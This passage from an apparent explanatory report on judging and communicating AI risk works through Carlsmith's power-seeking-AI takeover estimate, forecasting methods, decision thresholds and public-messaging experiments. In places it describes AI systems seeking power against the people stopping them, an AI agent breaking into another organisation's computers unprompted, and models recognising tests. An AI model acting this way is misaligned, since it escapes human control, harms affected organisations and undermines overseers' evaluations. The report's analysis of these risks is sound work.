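| Ambiguity | People disagree about what they are or which ones matter | May be well understood | Widespread reliance on chatbots for company |
| Ignorance | Not all known | Unknown | A kind of harm that nobody has thought of |

Ambiguity is easy to confuse with uncertainty, but it can remain even when the facts are known. If researchers found out exactly how many teenagers talk to a chatbot every evening, parents would still disagree about whether that was a harm, a comfort or both. More data would help much less than it would with facial recognition, because the parents disagree about what counts as harm.

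Ignorance is the hardest condition to take seriously because nobody can give a current example of it. Stirling takes his examples from the past. Chemists once thought certain halogenated hydrocarbons were harmless because they barely react with anything, and it took a long time to recognise that they were damaging the ozone layer. Before then, a risk assessment could have been competent in every detail and still omitted the ozone layer.

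A danger can belong to more than one condition. The use of AI to make a biological weapon is mostly a matter of uncertainty, because the outcome is clear enough but no one can say how likely a novice is to succeed. It may also be partly a matter of ignorance, if AI makes possible a kind of attack that no specialist has considered. Research can also make a danger harder to judge. *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing*, which draws on Stirling's work, notes that further learning often undermines what people thought they knew. For example, researchers who discovered that models can recognise a test had reason to be less sure about the tests they had already run.

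Many statisticians treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a person can always state, even under uncertainty. *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* objects that this stretches the word "uncertainty" to cover much more tractable problems. The statisticians have a point, because a government deciding whether to allow a new AI system will act on some view of the danger whether or not it writes down a number. But a 5% chance of extinction from AI rests on very different evidence from a 5% chance of rain tomorrow, and the number alone doesn't show the difference.

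Experts can be overconfident even in subjects with far more data than AI. Stirling examined 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave a very narrow range of uncertainty or none, yet their results differed by orders of magnitude, and a government could have used them to justify almost any ranking of the technologies. Energy researchers could at least measure power stations and pollution, while researchers who estimate the chance of extinction from AI have no past cases to study, so a narrow range around such an estimate is a reason to trust it less.

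## Methods for judging a complex risk step by step

Voters and governments have to take a view of AI's dangers even though there are no past catastrophes to count. They can break a danger into steps, compare it with similar cases, write down in advance what would change their minds, and work out how likely the danger must be to justify a precaution. These methods take some arithmetic but little technical knowledge, and each goes wrong in ways a careful person can learn to spot.

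### Breaking a danger into steps

*Decomposition* means splitting a big question into smaller ones, estimating each and combining the answers. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for Open Philanthropy, used this method to estimate the risk that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He focused on systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as hacking or scientific research, make plans, and understand what power would let them do. Such a system might seek power even if nobody wanted it to, because money and computers are useful for almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

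Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and the probability of each assumes that all the earlier premises are true. Open Philanthropy later paid for a group of superforecasters to estimate the same six probabilities, and Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
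| 1. People will be able to build such systems, at a feasible cost, by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
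| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's figures gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

Small changes in the probability of each premise can together change the total substantially. Raising each probability by ten percentage points, with a cap of 100%, gives a total of about 13%, and lowering each by ten gives about 1.6%. Few people could say whether their confidence in a premise is nearer 40% or 50%, so the total is only a rough estimate. Carlsmith's low and high figures produced totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

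Decomposition is better at showing where people disagree. The first four premises together give the chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage, which Carlsmith puts at 14% and the superforecasters at 10%. Nearly all the disagreement comes from the last two premises, which Carlsmith gives a combined probability of 38% and the superforecasters 2%. A reader choosing between them can therefore focus on whether people would regain control after a disaster of that size. Carlsmith points out that the last premise is also partly a question of ethics, so better forecasting wouldn't settle it.

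Readers can replace individual figures as the world changes. Someone who considers the first premise certain after the events of 2026, and keeps the other five figures the same, would get a total of 7.9%. Carlsmith raised his own total to more than 10% in May 2022. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, from late 2025, he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology would destroy humanity's future, though he didn't limit that figure to 2070 or to these six premises.

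### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six things that Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50% chance, which made the nomination about 2% likely. After Trump had done four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would do the other two, while the estimate from prediction markets was 74%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, used this case to describe what he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. He thinks people who multiply the probabilities of a list of steps tend to make three mistakes. They don't imagine how different the world would look if the early steps had already happened, so they give the later steps probabilities that are too low. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by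 dividing it into enough steps.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, made the same objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He pointed out that someone who gives every step about 50% will end up near 1.6% with six steps and 12.5% with three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between those figures, and Soares suspected that the format had influenced it more than the evidence had. His own rough figures gave 77% with three steps and 69% with six.

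Soares also showed that the result depends on whether catastrophe or survival is treated as the outcome that requires every step. Suppose human survival required at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a careful research culture (60%). The chance of survival would then be only 22.5%, although none of the three figures looks pessimistic. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly argues that asking how to avoid catastrophe, instead of how to reach lasting safety, may lead people to underestimate the danger.

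Carlsmith had anticipated part of this objection. He had tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of six. He also argued that some claims do require many things to go a certain way, such as the prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that not breaking a claim into steps can hide how much it requires.

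Others defended the method. Yudkowsky had criticised the programmer Jeff Kaufman for using it to estimate the chance that doctors could one day revive frozen bodies. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities already assumed success at the earlier steps, and asked for more examples before anyone called the approach a fallacy. A reader who had taken part in a forecasting tournament said that the top forecasters used the method all the time. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, in which someone makes an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen.

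Decomposition is still worth using despite this objection, but the result should be checked. One way is to estimate the overall probability directly before multiplying the steps. The superforecasters' direct estimate was 1%, five times the 0.2% that comes from multiplying their six estimates. Some of that gap may come from multiplying group medians, but a gap that large in one person's estimates would suggest that some of the step estimates were too low or the direct estimate was too high.

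### Comparing AI with other cases

Someone taking the *outside view* sets aside the details of the present case at first and asks how similar cases turned out. They choose a set of similar cases, called the *reference class*, and count how often the outcome occurred. They start from that rate, then adjust it for whatever is unusual about the present case.

If the outcome has never occurred, the rate is zero, but treating it as impossible would be overconfident. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for this problem, adds two imaginary cases, one in which the outcome occurred and one in which it didn't. If something has happened s times in n cases, the chance that it happens in the next case is:

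(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

The rule gives very different answers depending on what kind of thing AI is.

| AI is like | Record | Chance of the bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A new technology | None of 200 major technologies on an imaginary historian's list wiped out humanity | 1 ÷ 202, or 0.5% |
| Nuclear weapons | No nuclear attack in the 81 years since 1945 | 1 ÷ 83, or 1.2%, next year and about 35% by 2070 |
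| A more capable species | Humans came to dominate the other apes, one case out of one | 2 ÷ 3, or 67% |

None of these figures is a serious forecast of an AI catastrophe. The historian could list 2,000 technologies and get 0.05%, and no historian could have recorded a technology that killed everyone. A nuclear attack could be terrible without threatening humanity's survival. The third class contains only one case. Carlsmith also points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, and that people can control much of how they build AI, while chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

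One way to choose a class is to ask how the harm would come about. Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination isn't trying to spread or to avoid being cleaned up, whereas a power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to stop it. *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* therefore compares advanced AI to "a second advanced species". But much of the disagreement about AI risk is over whether AI would pursue goals of its own, so choosing the species class partly assumes the answer.

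A person who isn't sure which class fits can use several and give each a weight. Someone who is 90% confident that AI belongs with ordinary technologies and gives the species class the other 10% would get:

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 67% ≈ 7%.

Almost all of that comes from the class this person thinks is probably wrong. They should therefore choose the weights before doing the calculation, since it would be easy to adjust them afterwards until the total felt right.

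The outside view works better for smaller questions with more precedents, such as how governments respond to a warning. Soares cites COVID-19, which he calls a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicts that governments still won't stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling but pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that provoked a strong reaction. A reader could add other industrial accidents and count how often strict rules followed.

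Simple rules based on the past can be hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores forecasts on the first 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers are now known. Individual experts and superforecasters did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. But many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such formulas. The formulas would be less reliable if the trend suddenly broke.

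### Writing down signposts

A *signpost* is an observation that someone decides in advance will raise or lower their estimate of a risk. A useful signpost specifies an event, a deadline, a source that will show whether the event happened, and the new estimate for each outcome.

Suppose that in January 2026 a reader accepted all of Carlsmith's 2021 figures, including 40% for the third premise, that safe systems will be much harder to build. She chose this signpost: "By December, an AI agent will break into another organisation's computers without anyone telling it to." She gave this a 40% chance if the premise was true and 20% if it was false.

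The break-in at Hugging Face in July met her condition. Such an event was twice as likely if the premise was true as if it was false, so she doubles her odds from 40:60 to 80:60, a probability of 57%. Her estimate for all six premises together rises from 5.1% to 7.3%. If the year had passed without such an event, her probability for the premise would have fallen to 33% and her estimate for all six to 4.3%.

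People easily forget to lower a risk estimate when an event they were watching for doesn't happen. Anyone who would become more worried after the event has to become at least a little less worried if the deadline passes without it. By the same principle, Carlsmith accepted that the superforecasters' low estimates should reassure him somewhat, because higher ones would have made him more worried.

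A second signpost might be whether, by the end of 2026, AI models can design research that specialists would use. In METR's November test, staff judged none of the models' designs for new evaluations good enough, which suggests that models can't do this yet. This result should slightly lower a reader's estimate of the chance that AI will soon take over its own development. The next models may do better, so she would need to set a new deadline and check again.

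Signposts fail most often because their wording is vague. If the reader had written "an AI will go rogue", people who disagree about what "rogue" means could look at the same break-in and each claim to have been right. People are also tempted to choose signposts after the event, when almost anything can seem to confirm what they already believed.

A single result can cast doubt on every estimate that assumed slow progress. The tournament's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and its experts gave it an 8.6% chance. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

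### Deciding without agreeing on the probability

People who disagree about the size of a risk can still support the same precaution. The basic rule is to act when the probability of the harm, multiplied by the loss that the precaution would avoid, is greater than the precaution's cost. If a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100, the *decision threshold* is:

1 ÷ 100 = 1%.

If a precaution would prevent a loss of 100, someone who puts the risk at 2% expects it to save 2, and someone who puts the risk at 20% expects it to save 20. Both should support it if it costs less than 2, even if they still disagree about the risk. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, whose median estimate was 0.12%, should support it only if the loss were more than about 830 times the cost.

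The threshold rises if the precaution only works some of the time. A precaution that prevents a quarter of disasters avoids an average loss of 25, so the threshold becomes 4%, and the people who put the risk at 2% and 20% no longer agree on whether to take it.

Harm that nobody can reverse strengthens the case for delay. Imagine an AI system that would bring benefits of 10 but has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 100. Releasing it immediately is worth 5 on average:

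10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5.

A year of testing would cost 1 and reveal whether the system was dangerous. The company would then release it only in the 95% of cases where it was safe:

0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5.

Testing first is better, even though an immediate release would do more good than harm on average. But if people could limit the loss to 10 by reversing the damage, an immediate release would be worth 9.5, and the company shouldn't wait. The argument for delay also depends on the tests working, which is less certain now that models can often recognise them. Because of the evidence dilemma, a government that waits for proof before requiring such tests may act too late.

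Precautions can also cause harm. If the precaution that costs 1 also has a 3% chance of causing a loss of 50, its expected cost rises to 2.5 and the threshold rises to 2.5%. The person who puts the risk at 2% should now oppose it. For instance, a pause by one careful company might let a less careful one take the lead. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, said he would stop developing an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he thought the biggest question was whether a pause would persuade governments and competitors to act, or whether they would dismiss it and carry on.

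Disputed values are harder to put into the formula. Someone who counts only people alive today will see human extinction as a smaller loss than someone who also counts the generations that would never be born, so the second person's threshold will be much lower. If the loss is large enough, multiplication can justify almost any precaution against almost any imaginable disaster. Most people would reject that conclusion, but they have no agreed point at which to stop multiplying.

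A high risk estimate doesn't by itself determine what someone should do. Carlsmith believes the benefits of advanced AI don't currently justify the risk of anyone building superintelligence, and he supports coordinated limits on its development. He still took a job at Anthropic, because he thought the company probably did more good than harm and that he could help make its models safer. He also planned to accept shares in the company, which he acknowledges is a conflict of interest.

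### Whether people can learn to forecast better

Less than an hour of training can make people's forecasts somewhat more accurate. The best evidence comes from tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015, in which volunteers estimated the chances of events such as the Italian prime minister losing office. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned some of these volunteers to about 45 minutes of training. One version taught them to imagine alternative futures and use decision trees. The other, probability training, taught them to use reference classes, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Both versions improved accuracy, but probability training improved it more.

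The researchers measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is:

(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02.

If it doesn't happen, the score is 1.62. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions earns 0.5. These were the average scores in the second year, by when people made the forecast:

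| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Teams with probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Teams without training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Individuals with probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Individuals without training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

Training improved individuals' scores by about 8%, from 0.39 to 0.36 (lower is better). On yes-or-no questions, that is equivalent to always giving the actual outcome a 58% chance instead of 56%. The gain is modest but worthwhile for 45 minutes of training. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found improvements of 6% to 11% across four years of tournaments.

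Working in a team helped more than training did. The superforecasters did best, but they were the top 2% from the previous year and worked in special teams, so their scores don't show what an ordinary person could learn. The other volunteers also differed from the general public, since all had a university degree, 83% were men, and they had chosen to forecast in their spare time.

These skills may not carry over to rare catastrophes. The tournament's questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, so forecasters soon found out whether they had been right. They can't get that kind of practice with human extinction. Brier scores are also a poor test of small probabilities. If a disaster doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 5% chance scores 0.005 and one who gave it 0.1% scores almost zero. That difference would be negligible next to the much larger errors on ordinary questions, even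 though the first forecaster thought the disaster was 50 times as likely.

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no connection between participants' accuracy on questions with known answers and how worried they were about long-term risks. A citizen therefore can't assume that the best short-range forecasters have the best estimate of extinction risk. For questions that events will soon settle, though, combining forecasts is sensible, since the median of participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

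### An example: a biological attack with AI's help

These methods can also help with AI dangers other than loss of control. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates a 12% chance of existential catastrophe if people develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, by 2070. It attributes half of that chance to these other dangers. One of them is misuse, and a citizen might ask how likely it is that, in the next ten years, someone will use AI to make a biological weapon that kills at least 10,000 people. The figures below are only illustrative.

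She starts by breaking the danger into four steps, each assuming the ones before:

- AI gives novices much more help than a web search, and its safeguards don't stop them: 50%.
- Someone with that help makes a serious attempt: 40%.
- They overcome the practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials: 10%.
- The weapon kills at least 10,000 people: 25%.

The product is 0.5%. She then looks for routes she has missed and realises that a trained biologist could also use AI to work faster, so she raises her estimate to 1%.

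Next she takes the outside view. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed to kill anyone with biological weapons, and the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 killed five people. No terrorist has killed anywhere near 10,000 people this way in the past 50 years. Laplace's rule, applied year by year to that record, gives a 16% chance of such an attack in the next ten years. This is probably too high, because the rule doesn't account for how hard such an attack is, but 50 years without one isn't enough to rule the danger out. If she used natural pandemics as her reference class instead, she would learn more about how far a disease can spread than about whether anyone could make one.

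She chooses two signposts. She will raise her estimate if a controlled trial finds by the end of 2027 that novices with AI complete relevant laboratory tasks much more often than novices with only a web search. She will lower it if nearly all companies that sell made-to-order DNA refuse suspicious orders placed by testers.

Finally, she considers a law requiring those companies to check their customers and orders. Suppose the law costs 1, the attack would cost 1,000, and the checks would prevent a quarter of such attacks. The threshold is:

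1 ÷ (0.25 × 1,000) = 0.4%.

Her estimates of 1% and 16% are both above her threshold, so she can support the law without deciding between them. A neighbour who thinks the checks would stop only one attack in 20 would have a threshold of 2%. If he shared her estimate of 1%, he would oppose the law, and they would do better to discuss how well the checks work than how dangerous AI is.

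## What experiments show about communicating AI risk

Someone who talks about an AI danger may want to inform listeners or persuade them. Informing succeeds if listeners understand the evidence and its gaps, even if they disagree with the speaker, while persuading requires them to move towards a particular belief or action. Most experiments on messages about AI measure persuasion, and people who campaign on AI risk ran several of them.

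### Rules for informing

The best-known rules for informing people come from a 2020 article in *Nature* by Michael Blastland and colleagues, including the statistician David Spiegelhalter. *Be clear, be trustworthy* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2023) lists all five: inform rather than persuade, offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainties, state how good the evidence is, and "inoculate" people against misinformation by warning them about false claims before they meet them. Spiegelhalter's group at Cambridge, the Winton Centre, wants people to use the evidence to make up their own minds.

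A journalist following these rules could still report that an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face. She would add that most of the evidence about OpenAI's side came from OpenAI, and that the break-in doesn't show how likely extinction is. She would have to accept that her readers might end up less alarmed than she is. But they might also trust her reporting more, since Freiberger and Thomas report that people trust balanced information more.

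FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a test that compared several definitions of AI by checking what people understood. The two best definitions helped people understand that AI detects patterns in data and made them less likely to think of it as conscious.

### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

A 2023 editorial in Nature called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and urged people to discuss AI's present risks instead. Critics worry that attention to extinction makes people care less about harms such as biased software. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the Nature editorial and disputes it.

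*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines, each with a short text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would read about different topics in the same style.

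The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6% to 7% of the scale's range. The headlines did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. The best evidence of such a reduction came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for testing many hypotheses, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the third experiment didn't reproduce it. The correction was needed because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if all were false.

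The University of Zurich announced the results under the title *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Participants did consider present harms more likely than existential ones, but they gave both similar scores for impact. Taken literally, those scores would make biased software about as bad as the end of humanity, so they probably reflect how people use a ten-point scale more than how bad they think each harm would be.

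These experiments are good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't stop people from caring about wrongful arrests, at least for the length of a survey. They don't test another version of the critics' worry, which is that extinction could crowd out present harms in newspapers and legislatures. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so this could happen even if individual readers can worry about both.

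### Frightening, hopeful and human-sounding articles

Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" means existential risk) describes an experiment from a master's dissertation at Oxford. The experiment randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI catastrophe. One article was frightening, one stressed promising efforts to reduce the danger, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article most increased both people's estimates of the risk and their support for a six-month pause in AI development. About 9% of its readers called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal regulator, with no significant difference between them.

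Johanna tested too many things without firm hypotheses, so she asks readers to treat these results with caution. The experiment also used only one article for each tone, so another difference between the articles could explain the results.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans three articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The result for loss of control was inconclusive. The change in opinion about AI's effect on society is more reliable, because participants answered the same question before and after reading. The safety testing questions were different before and after, which may account for some of that change.

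Their main experiment tested whether wording matters. Another 718 people read neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems, and only some of the articles described the software in human terms. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to people's views, including how they divided responsibility for harm between the user, the developer and the AI. This is some evidence against the objection that talk of "rogue" agents lets companies escape blame. But the articles explained how AI works and didn't describe a break-in, and years of exposure to such language might affect people in ways that one sitting doesn't.

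### The Harvard book talk

The survey at Harvard in March 2026 is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because everyone who answered it had heard the same talk. The speaker was Nate Soares, whose book argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. He also co-wrote the paper on the survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, with Greg Kestin, who moderated the discussion and put counterarguments to him.

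About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys with answers that could be matched. Of these, 29 raised their estimate of existential risk, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The mean estimate rose by about 6 percentage points. The median rose by 20, but it is a less accurate guide to the change because people chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so it could only move in large jumps. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

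Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If many of them left because the talk hadn't convinced them, the matched answers exaggerate its effect. Some people may also have felt they were expected to be more worried after an hour on the subject. The survey supports only the conclusion that some newcomers in a receptive audience became more worried during the event. If the organisers had allocated seats by lottery and surveyed the people who missed out, they could have estimated how much of the change the talk caused.

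### Messages meant to make people act

The Seismic Foundation wants the public to demand rules for AI, so it needs messages that move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports its October 2025 test of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last.

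This method ranks messages against each other, with no control group that saw none, so a message's rank doesn't show whether it persuades people. Each theme also had so few messages that one bad one can give the whole theme a poor result, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health.

People may also be poor judges of what would make them act. In experiments with 14,779 people, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. The effects on attitudes did not correlate with the effects on behaviour, so campaigners who want signatures should measure them directly rather than rely on changes in attitude.

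Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why messages about extinction do badly. People push away reminders of death, exponential growth bias makes forecasts of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic, and people engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of these effects for AI.

Polling from 2026 fits the third reason better than the first. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% said they were concerned about human survival, and Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views. Both would be surprising if people simply shut out the thought of extinction. Yet few voters treat AI as a political priority. Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. The polls don't help test the second reason.

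Researchers could test the third reason directly. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports experiments on whether personalised scenarios make distant policy risks feel closer, comparing them with an expert's story and an interactive placebo. The experiments concerned science funding and satellites, but a similar one could describe what losing control of AI might mean for a participant's job or town.

Extinction may also have seemed implausible. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about a script in favour of AI safety rules. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, the script instead described the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants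 had never heard of. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". The test had no control group, and the firm also changed other parts of the script, so the story may not account for the whole effect.

The break-in is also a fair example for someone trying to inform people. Engagious presents it as science fiction becoming reality, but an informative version would also mention that the disclosed damage was limited and that experts disagree about what the incident implies for more capable systems.

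### Words and ranges

Disclosing uncertainty is hard because people understand words such as "likely" in very different ways. The IPCC tried to solve this by defining its terms. "Very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90%. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. Their answers were typically much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could look up the definitions. Printing the numbers next to the words brought the answers closer to the definitions, and researchers later found similar results in 24 countries. If the writer of an AI report uses "very unlikely" for a 5% chance of catastrophe, many readers may think the chance is 30%.

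Scientists often fear that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,122 people. Some read only an estimate, for example that Britain had 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows how their reactions differed from those of people who read only the estimate. Differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers normally vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

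| Reaction | Range | Words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.45 | +1.17 |
| Trust in the number | −0.17 (not significant) | −0.75 |
| Trust in the report's writers | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |

A second experiment again found that expressing uncertainty in words reduced trust in the number, but did not find that it reduced trust in its source. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested ranges for COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people. Trust in the number fell slightly at most, and trust in the source didn't fall. These averages can hide opposite reactions. In older studies reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25–49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

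Any loss of trust in a number makes it less useful for persuading people, but a small loss may be a success when the aim is to inform them, because people should rely less on an uncertain number.

These results may not apply to AI catastrophe. The unemployment range concerned the present and extended only about 5% either side of the estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the two sides' median estimates for an existential catastrophe were 0.12% and 20%. A reader who saw that range might reasonably conclude that the experts don't know how likely a catastrophe is.

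### Natural frequencies

*Natural frequencies* present a risk as counts of cases instead of percentages. They are most useful when people have to combine several probabilities. Suppose 1% of AI models are dangerous, and a safety test flags 90% of the dangerous models but also 10% of the safe ones. Many people would assume that a flagged model is probably dangerous. Counting gives a different impression:

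- Of 1,000 models, 10 are dangerous, and the test flags 9 of them.
- The other 990 are safe, and the test flags 99 of those.
- So only 9 of the 108 flagged models, about 8%, are dangerous.

In 1995, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people problems of this kind. People solved about 16% correctly when the problems used percentages, and 46% when they used natural frequencies.

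Natural frequencies work better for dangers that recur, such as false facial recognition matches, than for human extinction. The statement that AI destroys humanity "in 5 out of 100 worlds like ours" may be easier to picture than a 5% chance, but it could make an expert's judgement look like data.

### A single number for doom

People who argue about AI often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to an AI catastrophe. Field cites two extremes: the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

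Numbers make disagreements easier to see than words do. Two people who both call a risk "serious" could mean 1% and 50%, but if they give figures of 2% and 20%, they clearly disagree. However, the figures don't show what the disagreement is about, and people who give the same figure may still disagree.

"Doom" can mean that everybody dies, or it can include a future in which people survive but permanently lose power. The time span matters just as much. If the risk were 10% in every decade, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 would be:

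1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 0.54, or 54%.

Someone who says 10% and someone who says 54% could therefore hold exactly the same view.

A p(doom) figure also depends on conditions that the number doesn't show. Suppose two researchers agree that superintelligence, if anyone builds it this century, has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. One thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody will build it, so her p(doom) is 20%. The other thinks that chance is only 5% because he expects governments to prevent it, so his p(doom) is 2%. In the Harvard survey, people were told to assume that companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". The 2023 survey of AI researchers did not include this condition.

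Field notes that the online debate has become tribal, with labels like "doomer" and "accelerationist". When someone's risk estimate shows which side they are on, changing it can look disloyal, which discourages people from revising their estimates as evidence arrives.

"AI researchers say there's a 5% chance of doom" is a typical claim of this kind. A fuller version would be:

In late 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The question included no deadline and no assumptions about what governments would do. Only about 15% of the invited researchers took part. Their answers are personal judgements, and they predate the AI agents of 2026.

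That statement is too long for a headline. A shorter version could say that researchers' typical (median) estimate in 2023 was 5%, that they disagreed widely, and that "doom" included permanent loss of power. A campaigner trying to alarm people could quote the mean, 16.2%, which is equally accurate. Someone trying to inform them would explain that the mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very high estimates.

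### Fatalism and softened messages

Some people who take AI risk seriously think it is a mistake to frighten the public. They worry that people who expect a catastrophe and see no way to prevent it will become fatalistic and stop paying attention.

The limited evidence so far doesn't support this. In Johanna's experiment, people who read either the frightening or the hopeful article were more likely than the control group to say they would look for information and talk about the risk. The effects were small, though, and participants stated their intentions just after reading one article. Years of alarming news might wear people down in a way that a single article can't.

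Johanna's results suggest that a frightening message may lack a reason to believe regulation would work. The hopeful article made regulation seem more effective, which seems to have increased support for it. A writer can explain what governments or citizens could do about a danger without downplaying it. A writer who wants to inform people should also say how well those measures are likely to work.

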